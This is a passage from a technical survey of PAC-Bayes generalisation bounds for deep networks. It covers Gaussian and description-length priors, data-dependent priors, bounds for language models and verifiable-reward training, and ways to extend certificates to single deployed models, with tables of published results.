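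A broad Gaussian prior goes far over this budget. If the network stops working when the noise on its weights exceeds a tenth of the prior's noise, the formula for two Gaussians in the previous section gives 1.8 nats per weight, even for weights that training never moved, or 1.8 million nats in total. To stay within the budget, the posterior's noise would have to be at least 81 per cent of the prior's. A narrower prior reduces this term but increases the other, the squared distance |w − w₀|²/(2σ²), which grows a hundredfold when σ shrinks tenfold. The bound is informative only if some σ keeps both terms small.

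Researchers have found two ways around this. One fits the Gaussian prior to the problem without invalidating the proof, and the other replaces the Gaussian with a prior that favours networks with short descriptions.

### Optimising the bound from a random start

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They built on Langford and Caruana (2001), who had computed bounds for networks with two hidden units by testing how much noise each weight could take on its own before the training error rose. In a large network, a single weight hardly affects the error, so this test is not very informative. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to minimise the bound itself, adjusting every weight and its noise level together.

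They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights rather than on zero, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data. Their smallest one-layer network had 471,000 parameters, with initial weights drawn at a standard deviation of 0.04. If they had centred a prior with the same standard deviation on zero, the initial weights' distance from zero would have added about 180,000 nats to the divergence before training began. The divergence they achieved was 5,144 nats.

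The prior's variance also matters, and no single value suits every network. Dziugaite and Roy allowed the values σ² = 0.1 × e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave the bound for each j a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so the learner can pick the best j after seeing the data. This choice adds 2 ln j + 0.5 nats to the bound's complexity term. They started the search at a variance of about 0.0025, where j is 370 and the added term is 12 nats, which is negligible next to 55,000 examples.

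The training error r(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, so nobody can compute it exactly. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from the posterior and used a second kl bound to allow for the sampling error. This added 0.01 to the failure probability, which left their certificates holding with probability 0.965.

The data were MNIST images of handwritten digits, grouped into two classes (0–4 and 5–9). Each fully connected network was first trained in the ordinary way to near-perfect accuracy, and the bound was then optimised for 200,000 further steps.

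| Hidden layers × units | Parameters | KL (nats) | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, randomised network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
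| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

The certificates are about five to six times the test error of the randomised network, but they grow slowly with network size. The largest network has five times as many parameters as the first, and its divergence is only 1.7 times as large. The tightest known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks run from 26 million to 187 million, so a bound on the whole class would be useless with 55,000 examples.

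In the last row, the labels were set by coin flips. The network learned almost all of them, with a training error of 0.7 per cent, but did no better than chance on new images. After optimisation, the divergence was 3.7 nats per example and the randomised network's training error had risen to 11 per cent. So the bound distinguishes a network that has learned something general from one of the same shape that has memorised its data, even though both fit their training labels.

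Later methods have improved on these figures. On the harder ten-class version of MNIST, they give an error bound of 11.6 per cent without using any data for the prior, and below 2 per cent when they use data for it.

### Better training objectives

Dziugaite and Roy minimised the version of the bound that uses Pinsker's inequality, because it has a simple formula, and then computed the certificate by inverting the kl exactly. The formula used in training still affects the result, because each formula makes gradient descent trade training error against KL divergence at a different rate.

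In the previous section's running example, with 1,000 examples, a training error of 0.02 and a divergence of 20 nats, removing one nat of divergence lowers the certificate under the exact bound as much as removing 0.0008 of training error. Under Pinsker's version, removing one nat is equivalent to removing 0.0021 of training error, nearly three times as much. A network trained on Pinsker's version therefore stays too close to its prior.

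*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) compared Pinsker's version with two alternatives from the previous section, the refined formula of Rivasplata and colleagues and the bound of Thiemann and colleagues. On ten-class MNIST, with a prior centred on random weights, the refined formula gave the best certificates, 31.6 per cent for a fully connected network and 21.7 per cent for a convolutional one. Pinsker's version gave 33.0 and 22.8 per cent.

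García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived two tighter formulas. With b for the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer bound, as before, the first is

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + b + √(2 r(Q) b).

It improves on Tolstikhin and Seldin's formula by replacing 2b with b. In the running example it gives 0.0801, compared with 0.0898 from the refined formula and 0.0711 from exact inversion. At zero training error it gives 0.0271, almost the same as the 0.0268 from exact inversion.

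The second formula replaces b with (1 − r(Q))b in the refined formula:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (1 − r(Q))b + √( 2 r(Q)(1 − r(Q))b + (1 − r(Q))²b² ).

This helps most when the training error is high. At a training error of 0.80 and the same b, it gives a bound of 0.899, compared with 0.917 from Pinsker and an exact value of 0.882. For mid-range error rates, Pinsker is still the best of the simple formulas.

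They also showed that gradient descent can follow the exact bound without these formulas, because the slope of the inverse kl can be computed explicitly. The error rate itself, however, has no useful gradient, because a small change in a weight usually changes no predictions. Networks therefore train on cross-entropy, but the best trade-off between cross-entropy and KL differs from the best trade-off between errors and KL. García-Pérez and colleagues noticed that cross-entropy and the error rate rise and fall almost in proportion during training, so they rescaled the cross-entropy gradient by the ratio of the two losses' running averages.

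On MNIST, with a fully connected network and a random prior, training on cross-entropy gave certificates of 42.5 per cent with the older refined formula, 33.5 with the first new one and 35.6 with the exact bound. Rescaling brought these to 34.5, 32.9 and 32.5. Also tuning a coefficient on the KL term brought all three to 31.5 per cent, about what Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for a network of the same shape. The main advantage of the new formulas is that they need less tuning.

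On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the exact objective gave an error bound of 73.8 per cent for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters and 75.8 per cent for one with 315,722. Guessing gives an error rate of 90 per cent. For larger networks, the optimiser left the posterior at the prior, and the bound was vacuous. A description-length prior had already given a bound of 58.2 per cent in 2022, so the conference version, *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (2026), wrongly presents its bounds as the first on the error rate for CIFAR-10 networks without a data-dependent prior.

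### Priors trained on part of the data

A random prior is a poor guess at where training will end. The learner can make a much better guess by training the prior on some of the examples and computing the bound on the rest, which keeps the proof valid. The posterior may still use every example. Only the training error and the value of m in the bound must come from the remaining examples.

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed this in 2006 for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers in a transformed space, and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed it further in 2012. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues applied it to deep networks with the following steps:

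1. Start from random weights and train an ordinary network on 50 or 70 per cent of the data. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the prior overfitted easily without it.
2. Centre the prior on the resulting weights, with the same noise level on each.
3. Start the posterior at the prior and minimise the bound by gradient descent.
4. Sample 150,000 networks from the posterior, measure their errors on the examples that the prior has not seen, and invert the kl.

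They used the certificate to select settings such as the noise level and learning rate. A union bound over the settings accounts for this selection, and even 42 million combinations would add only 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the kl bound on 30,000 examples.

On MNIST, training the prior on half the data cut the certificate of the fully connected network from 31.6 to 2.8 per cent, with a test error of 2.0 per cent. For the convolutional network, the certificate fell from 21.7 to 1.55 per cent, with a test error of 1.0 per cent, and the divergence fell from about 6,200 nats to a few. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy had trained the prior on all of the data and corrected for the reuse with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the result. Their certificate for the fully connected network was 21 per cent with a test error of 12 per cent, or 65 per cent with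 a test error of 6 per cent, so splitting the data was simpler and gave a far tighter certificate.

The method also scaled to CIFAR-10. A 15-layer network with about 13 million parameters, whose prior was trained on 70 per cent of the data, had a certificate of 16.7 per cent and a test error of 14.8 per cent.

However, the prior's own test error was already 14.9 per cent, so the posterior had learned almost nothing more. If the prior's error rate on the 15,000 remaining examples was the same, a plain test-set bound at the same confidence would have certified about 16.0 per cent for the prior alone, slightly better than the PAC-Bayes guarantee. When the posterior did learn something, the certificate was worse. A nine-layer network with a prior trained on half the data improved from 25.2 to 23.1 per cent test error under one objective, but its certificate was 37.3 per cent, compared with 29.0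 per cent under an objective that barely improved the network.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found the same pattern in several published results, where a Hoeffding bound on the prior's errors on held-out data was at least as good as the PAC-Bayes certificate. García-Pérez and colleagues left data-dependent priors out of their experiments for this reason. The certificates are valid and useful, but most of the learning happens while the prior is being trained, which the bound does not count. When examples are scarce, there are also fewer to divide between training the prior and computing the bound.

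### Turning bits into nats

Description length offers a prior that needs no training data. Fix a code in advance that assigns a distinct string of bits to each network it can express. There are at most 2^b strings of length b. Give a network with a b-bit description the prior weight μ(b) × 2^(−b), where μ is some distribution over lengths. The weights then add up to at most 1. If the posterior puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence is

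KL(Q||P) ≤ b ln 2 − ln μ(b).

The first term is the 0.69 nats per bit from the weighted-list bound in the first section. The second is the number of nats needed to tell the decoder how long the description is. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) treats all lengths up to 2^72 bits as equally likely, which makes the second term 50 nats. Lotfi and colleagues made longer descriptions less likely, which reduced the term to about 2 ln b for a description of b bits, or 16 nats for 3,000 bits.

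Like the weighted-list bound, this one applies to a single fixed network, but that network must be the compressed one.

Under the fast-rate form 1 − e^(−KL/m), a network with no training errors has an error bound of 50 per cent when its description uses one bit per training example. For MNIST, with 60,000 training examples, that is 7.5 kilobytes. A network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each takes four megabytes, more than 500 times as much.

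Zhou and colleagues used compression methods developed to fit networks onto phones. They took LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, removed all but 1.5 per cent of its weights and rounded the remaining ones to a small set of shared values. This let them describe the network in 8.1 kilobytes. Adding Gaussian noise to the remaining weights reduced this to 6.2 kilobytes. If a network works equally well at many nearby settings, its weights can be specified less precisely, which lowers the KL divergence. The final description gave an upper bound of 46 per cent on the network's error rate on MNIST.

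On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they compressed a version of the MobileNet network to 350 kilobytes and certified an error rate of at most 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. This was the first informative bound for a realistic network on that dataset, but it was too loose to be of much use. They estimated that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy would need to fit into about 30 kilobytes for a sharp bound.

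### Training in a random subspace

Zhou and colleagues trained a full network and compressed it afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network that was easy to describe from the start. They wrote its weights as

θ = θ₀ + Aw,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, w is a list of k adjustable numbers and A is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The network might have a million weights while k is a few hundred or a few thousand. A decoder can regenerate θ₀ and A from a random seed chosen in advance, so only w needs describing. An ordinary random matrix of this size is slow to multiply, and they replaced it with one built from two much smaller matrices.

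They then rounded each number in w to one of L levels, learning the levels and the numbers together. Arithmetic coding, which gives common levels shorter codes, brings the description down to at most

⌈kH⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ k⌉) + 2 bits.

H is the entropy of the level frequencies, in bits, and the middle term is the number of bits needed to store the levels and how often each occurs. For example, with 1,000 numbers, seven levels and an entropy of 2 bits, the description takes 2,184 bits, or about 1,530 nats with the length overhead. On MNIST, this would give an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on the error rate if the network made no training errors. In practice, a network restricted to so few directions does make some. Raising k reduces the errors but lengthens the description, so the learner tries several values of k and uses a few extra bits to record which one it chose.

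With this method, a LeNet-5 for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes instead of 6.2, and the certificate fell from 46 to 11.6 per cent. On ImageNet, the description shrank from 350 to 46 kilobytes, but the certificate improved only from 96.5 to 93.5 per cent. With the labels of CIFAR-10 shuffled, every choice of k gave a vacuous bound, in line with Dziugaite and Roy's random-label run.

The table compares the best certificates of the methods so far, in per cent. Lower is better.

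| Prior | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian at random weights, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 21.7 | 90.0 | – |
| Gaussian at random weights, García-Pérez and colleagues | 31.5 | 73.8 | – |
| Description length, Zhou and colleagues | 46 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Description length in a subspace, Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6 | 58.2 | 93.5 |
| Gaussian trained on part of the data, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 1.55 | 16.7 | – |
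| Subspace centred on a network trained on part of the data, Lotfi and colleagues | 1.4 | 16.6 | 40.9 |

The subspace method also allows a form of transfer, in which θ₀ is a network already trained on a different dataset and networks close to it get short descriptions. Starting from ImageNet weights lowered the certificate from 58.2 to 35.1 per cent for CIFAR-10 and from 94.6 to 81.3 per cent for CIFAR-100. The prior is valid because the earlier training used other data. The bound covers only what the network learned on the new task, so the earlier training can be arbitrarily complicated. When the two tasks have little in common, good networks for the new task may lie far from θ₀ and therefore have long descriptions.

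Lotfi and colleagues took their results as evidence about why networks generalise, which *Position* (2025) disputes, but the certificates are valid either way.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. In December 2023, Lotfi and colleagues extended the subspace method to these models in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models*. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a uniform share of 10 per cent, no token can have a loss above about 13.1 nats. The bound applies once the loss is rescaled, with a margin proportional to the range of the loss.

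To keep descriptions short, they trained small additions to the weights, in the style of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a large weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. They restricted the entries of the thin matrices to a random subspace.

The examples in this bound are whole documents, because tokens within a document depend on one another. That wastes most of the data. Suppose a training set has 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the model's description takes one megabyte, or 5.5 million nats. The margin in McAllester's bound is then about 53 per cent of the range of the loss, compared with 1.7 per cent if every token counted as an example.

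*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) uses martingales to derive a bound that treats individual tokens as data points. At each position in the training text, a fixed model has an expected loss over the distribution of the next token, given the text so far. The difference between the actual loss and this expected loss averages zero, whatever came before. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality gives it the same kind of margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives a sum of independent terms. The prior enters as before, through a union bound over descriptions.

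The drawback is that this bound limits only the expected loss when someone redraws the next token after each passage in the training text. It does not directly cover passages that never occurred in training, whereas a bound over documents covers new documents from the same source.

With so many more examples, the model can have a much longer description. The document-level bounds were vacuous for models with billions of parameters, and the heavily compressed models they covered wrote poor text. The token-level bounds allowed milder compression, including structured matrices and rounding the weights after training, and were informative for models up to LLaMA2-70B. As a rough illustration, storing each of that model's 70 billion parameters in 2 bits gives a description of 97 billion nats. With two trillion training tokens, the margin would be about 16 per cent of the range of the loss. These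 were the first informative bounds for models that people used, although stronger models have long since replaced LLaMA2.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from a later stage of training, in which the model writes answers and is rewarded for those that a program verifies as correct. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first informative bounds for this kind of training in models with billions of parameters.

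The earlier proofs assume that a fixed model has a fixed loss on each example. Here the model samples its answer at random from a distribution that depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues used the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. The trick samples a token by adding independent random noise to the model's score for every token in the vocabulary and picking the token with the largest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the noise has the same distribution for every model.

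Let m be the number of prompts, n the number of answers sampled for each, and b the length of the model's description in bits. For a reward between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

expected reward ≥ average reward in training − (1 + 1/√n) √[ (b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ].

The 1/√n term covers the randomness of the answers, and sampling more answers makes it as small as desired. The rest depends on the number of prompts, which is fixed.

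Only the final model's description enters the bound, so the learner can use a model of any size to search for it. Zhu and colleagues did this in three stages. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary LoRA correction to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They then trained a student with only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. The student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, a method called on-policy distillation. Finally, they rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five levels and encoded them.

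| Domain | Training prompts | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 |
| Database queries (text to SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 |

Each student thus differs from the base model by less than a kilobyte. Estimating its accuracy from 4,096 prompts with 64 answers each lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 2.2 percentage points at δ = 0.05. For mathematics, the formula gives a margin of 8.6 points, so the guaranteed accuracy is 10.9 points below the measured accuracy. For database queries, with over five times as many prompts, the gap is 6.0 points.

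Across the four domains, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small student directly by reinforcement learning, instead of by distillation, lowered the bound by 15 per cent on average. An ordinary LoRA correction to the same base model gave vacuous bounds however coarsely it was rounded.

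To certify the student's accuracy in another domain, Zhu and colleagues instead used a test-set bound, which needs labelled examples from that domain but has no penalty for description length. In nine of the twelve pairings of training and target domain, the student's certified accuracy was still above the base model's. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains, while training on database queries slightly worsened the result for mathematics.

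The guarantee also requires the base model to be independent of the prompts, since the prior favours models close to it. Several of the datasets, including the MMLU questions in the general-knowledge set, were public years before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If the base model was trained on any of them, the prior depends on the data and the guarantee does not hold.

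## Does the guarantee cover the single model that is deployed?

Most of the bounds so far limit R(Q), the average risk of predictors drawn from the posterior, but people who deploy a network usually want one fixed set of weights. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer and random variation would erode trust.

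A low average doesn't guarantee that any particular predictor is good. Suppose a posterior puts a thousandth of its weight on a predictor that is always wrong and the rest on perfect ones. Then R(Q) is 0.001, but the bad predictor has a risk of 1. Leblanc and Germain state the relation exactly. For a predictor h, let a be the randomised predictor's error rate on the examples that h gets wrong, and b its error rate on the examples that h gets right. Then

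R(Q) = a·R(h) + b·(1 − R(h)).

Since b is at least zero, R(h) is at most R(Q)/a. In the example a is 0.001, so the limit is 1, which any predictor satisfies. To bound the risk of a single predictor, we need either a reason why a can't be small or an argument that doesn't use the average risk R(Q).

### Majority votes

A weighted majority vote asks every predictor for its answer and returns the answer with the largest total posterior weight. It is deterministic, and its risk is at most twice that of the randomised predictor. To see why, let W be the posterior weight of the predictors that get a random new example wrong. The vote can only be wrong if W is at least 1/2, and W averages R(Q), so Markov's inequality gives

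R(vote) ≤ Prob(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2R(Q).

In the running example (1,000 examples, a training error of 0.02, a KL divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05), the certificate doubles from 7.1 per cent to 14.2 per cent for the vote.

The factor of two is exact only if voters holding exactly half the weight are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, and no voters are wrong otherwise. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, point out that in practice the vote usually does better than the randomised predictor, because the voters' mistakes partly cancel. If ten voters have equal weight and each is wrong on a different tenth of the examples, the factor-two bound is 0.2, although the vote is never wrong. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) notes that diversity among voters raises the average risk, even though a majority vote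 depends on that diversity to work well.

Masegosa and colleagues therefore use the tandem loss, the probability that two voters drawn independently from the posterior are both wrong on the same example. The tandem loss equals the average of W², so Markov's inequality applied to W² shows that the vote's risk is at most four times the tandem loss. With the ten voters, the tandem loss is 0.01 and the bound is 0.04. But if all voters are identical, the tandem bound is twice as large as the previous bound. An older alternative, the C-bound, also uses the variance of W and gives zero for the ten voters. It is never looser than the tandem bound when both use the true quantities, but it is harder to estimate from data because those quantities also appear in its denominator.

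The tandem bound also needs more data, since drawing two voters doubles the KL divergence. In the running example it can't go below 18.4 per cent, even if the tandem loss on the training examples is zero. With 10,000 examples and the same divergence, this minimum drops to 1.9 per cent, while the factor-two bound is 6.5 per cent. In experiments with random forests, minimising the factor-two bound typically made the vote worse on test data because it concentrated the weight on a few good trees, while minimising the tandem bound typically didn't make the vote worse.

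Leblanc and Germain reduce the factor of two by finding a better lower limit on a, the share of voting weight held by wrong voters when the majority vote is wrong. With three equally weighted voters, at least two must be wrong for the majority vote to be wrong, so a is at least 2/3 and the factor falls to 1.5. Their bounds were up to twice as tight as common alternatives, though sometimes with lower accuracy.

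For a linear classifier with two classes and a Gaussian posterior, the majority vote over draws from the posterior makes the same predictions as the classifier at the posterior's centre. This is because the noise is symmetric, so more than half of the draws agree with the centre at every input. A deep network has no such symmetry, so the vote is an ensemble of many networks, and its guarantee doesn't apply to the single network that training produced.

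### Bounds for a single draw

Another option is to draw one predictor from the posterior and keep it. Disintegrated bounds, which go back to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007, cover this predictor directly. In a form that Viallard and colleagues attribute to Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of both the data and h,

kl( r(h) | R(h) ) ≤ [ ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m.

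For a single model h drawn from Q, the bound replaces the KL divergence with log(Q(h)/P(h)), whose average over Q is the KL divergence. The proof multiplies e^(m·kl(r(h)|R(h))) by P(h)/Q(h). The average of this product over draws from Q is at most the average of the exponential over the prior P, which has an expected value over training samples of at most 2√m. Applying Markov's inequality and taking logarithms then gives the bound.

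For two Gaussians with equal variance, the log ratio is the KL divergence plus a random term with mean zero. In the running example, the log ratio has a mean of 20 nats and a standard deviation of 6.3. If the drawn model's training error is also 0.02, a log ratio at the mean gives the same bound as before, 7.1 per cent, and one standard deviation above the mean gives 7.9 per cent.

The drawback is that the guarantee covers only one draw from the one posterior that a fixed algorithm produces from the data, and no longer holds for all posteriors at once. A learner who draws ten networks and keeps the best must divide δ by ten.

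Viallard and colleagues proved a version with a Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole posterior rather than on the predictor drawn. For a chosen order α above 1, it is

D_α(Q||P) = ln E_P[ (Q/P)^α ] / (α − 1),

and the bound becomes

kl( r(h) | R(h) ) ≤ [ D_α(Q||P) + ((2α−1)/(α−1)) ln(2/δ) + ln(2√m) ] / m.

At α = 2, the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is twice the KL divergence, and the term for δ triples to 3 ln(2/δ), so the certificate in the running example rises to 10.4 per cent. But the Rényi version is better suited to training. The log ratio is hard to minimise because it changes with every draw, and the steadier Rényi version gave better results for neural networks.

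Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, found the opposite for majority votes. They placed the posterior over the voters' weights, so each draw was a complete vote. The log-ratio version consistently gave tighter certificates than the Rényi version, but it was slower to train on most of the multiclass datasets and on three of the binary ones. Both versions gave certificates only slightly looser than a bound on the average over random votes, and much tighter than the factor-two and tandem bounds, which were vacuous on one dataset. In the multiclass experiments, however, the guarantee covered a weighted average of the risks of two votes, whose voters were trained on opposite halves of the data, so neither vote had its own certificate.

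For a neural network, the randomly drawn model is the trained network with noise added to its weights, so the guarantee covers a slightly different network from the one training produced.

### Rounded weights

If a posterior puts all its probability on one network, no network has to be drawn at random. The KL divergence of such a posterior is finite only if the possible models form a discrete set, as they do under the description-length priors of the previous section. That section's certificates for compressed networks and language models therefore already cover single, fixed models, but only in their compressed form.

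Every network stored on a computer belongs to a discrete set, but at full precision its description is far too long for a useful bound. The learner has to round the weights coarsely or describe only a small change to an existing network. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a network on part of the data and then used the rest to learn a change to it that took 30 to 40 bytes to describe. The error bound was 2.5 per cent on MNIST, where the test error was 0.9 per cent, and 20.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 15.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the change barely improved the network, if at all, so nearly all the learning had happened in the first stage.

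### From the average to the mean weights

Training usually produces the centre w of a Gaussian posterior, and this is the network people want to use. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* gives the exact cost of moving the guarantee to it. The Jensen gap is the loss at the centre minus the average loss under the posterior's noise. It is zero if the loss is linear in the weights, and otherwise it measures how much the loss curves around w. Rearranging the definitions gives

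R(w) − r(w) = [ R(Q) − r(Q) ] + [ Jensen gap on new data − Jensen gap on the training data ].

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits the first bracket. The second is the additional cost, and it stays small if the loss and the network are smooth, meaning that their slopes change gradually. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length at most ρ satisfies

R(w) ≤ r(w) + √[ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2(m−1)) ] + 2cρσ √[ (β²J + ℓ²H)/m ] + 8σ²B √[ 2 ln(8/δ)/m ].

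ℓ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's outputs, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. J and H measure the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, σ²B bounds the size of the Jensen gap, and c is a constant that can be set to √π. Halving σ halves the third term and quarters the fourth if the other quantities stay the same, but it quadruples the KL divergence when the prior has the same variance as the posterior.

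Earlier methods for extending the guarantee to the mean weights relied on margins, requiring the correct class to outscore the others by enough that the noise couldn't change the answer. At least one of these methods leaves an error term that doesn't vanish as m grows, whereas the smoothness terms all shrink like 1/√m. However, the error rate is not smooth, so the bound has to use a smooth loss that lies above it.

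A bound can cover the deployed network unchanged, but such bounds have so far been too loose to be useful. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, the smoothness bound on the error rate was 1 at the true sample size, which rules nothing out. Comparing it with a margin bound required putting sample sizes of 6 billion and 100 billion into the formulas. The comparison also replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values seen in training, so even those figures are not guaranteed bounds. As the network got wider, the smoothness bound grew more slowly than the margin bound, while the test error fell slightly.

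### Certifying a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues also leave the deployed network unaltered, and they get informative numbers. They certify a simpler model, the surrogate, and measure how often it disagrees with the target, the network that people will use. If the target f is wrong on an example, then either the surrogate h is wrong too or the two give different answers. So

R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h disagree.

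Checking for disagreement requires no labels, so the learner can run both models on fresh unlabelled inputs and apply a test-set bound to the number of disagreements. The target can have any architecture and training procedure, as long as neither model was trained on these inputs.

The targets were a convolutional network for MNIST, with a test error of 0.5 per cent, and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8 per cent. The researchers set aside a tenth of the training images for validation and a fifth of the remainder for measuring disagreement. The table gives the certificates for both targets, in per cent, at 99 per cent confidence.

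| How the surrogate was obtained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset of the examples | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Small correction with a short description | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian posterior around a pretrained network | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Trained on a small subset chosen by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.9 | 57.1 |
| No surrogate: bound based on a partition of the inputs | 86.6 | 90.6 |

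The best result doesn't use PAC-Bayes. Its surrogate was trained on a random subset of the labelled examples, so the rest could serve as a test set for it. The target could train on all the labelled examples, but then none of them could be used to test it directly.

Adding the two terms is pessimistic because it counts every disagreement as a mistake by the target. With the Gaussian posterior on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's certificate was 14.0 per cent, and adding the disagreement term gave the target a certificate of 28.1 per cent. But the surrogate's test error was 11.3 per cent, about twice the target's, so the surrogate was wrong in more of the disagreements than the target was. A target can therefore have a worse certificate than its surrogate even when it is more accurate.

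The method is worthwhile only when labels are scarce. The disagreement set for CIFAR-10 had about 9,000 images. If their labels were available and the target made 5.8 per cent errors on them, a plain test-set bound would be about 6.6 per cent, far below the method's 17.4 per cent.

Bazinet and colleagues also trained surrogates to imitate two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Because each surrogate learned from the unlabelled reviews too, its description length counted twice in the bound, once for its own risk and once for its disagreement with the language model. The loss had a maximum of 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, although both models had test losses of about 0.01.

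The disagreement term is useful even without a certified surrogate. According to the bound, rounding the weights of these two models to 4 bits changed their answers on at most about 2 per cent of new reviews. So the rounded version's error rate is at most about two percentage points above the original's, even though neither model has an informative certificate of its own.

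## Does a tight bound explain why a model generalises?

A bound can certify a low error rate without explaining it. The clearest case is the test-set bound, which applies equally well to a neural network, a lookup table and a lucky guess, and so doesn't show why the network did well. To explain generalisation, a bound would have to link the low error to some property of the data, the network or the training, and get worse when that property is absent.

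Researchers disagree about whether PAC-Bayes bounds explain why a model generalises. Lotfi and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2022 paper that their bounds were tight enough to explain generalisation. Picard-Weibel and colleagues argued in 2025 that a good certificate mostly reflects a prior that was already good.

### Only the prior's training errors matter

Picard-Weibel and colleagues study bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average training error and a divergence from the prior. McAllester's bound, the Seeger–Maurer bound and Catoni's bounds are examples. Their theorem shows that the best certificate any posterior can achieve depends only on the distribution of training errors among predictors drawn from the prior. The architecture and the source of the data affect this certificate only if they change that distribution.

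Suppose we group the predictors by training error. Given any posterior Q, we can keep the total probability it gives each group but redistribute that probability within the group in proportion to the prior P. This leaves the average training error unchanged. It also replaces the ratio Q/P within each group with its average under P, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence can't increase. The best posterior is therefore the prior multiplied by some function of the training error, and we can find that function from the histogram of training errors under the prior.

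Shuffling the labels of MNIST gives every predictor a true error rate of about 90 per cent, so a valid certificate can rarely be lower. If the prior produced the same distribution of training errors on the real labels, the best certificate would be the same too. A useful certificate therefore requires a prior under which low training errors are more common with real labels than with shuffled ones. The prior has to favour good predictors before training starts, and the bound does not explain why it does.

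The theorem also helps explain why the KL divergence in experiments often does not grow with the size of the network. For the best posterior, this divergence is between two distributions of training error, which are one-dimensional however many parameters the network has. The theorem does not cover some bounds, such as those that also use the variance of the losses. If the learner considers only Gaussian posteriors, the histogram gives a lower limit on the certificate, which the learner may not reach.

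### How much prior mass a certificate needs

For Catoni's linear bound we can work out how good the prior must be. With the Gibbs posterior, the bound equals

−(1/λ) ln E_P[e^(−λr)] + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8m).

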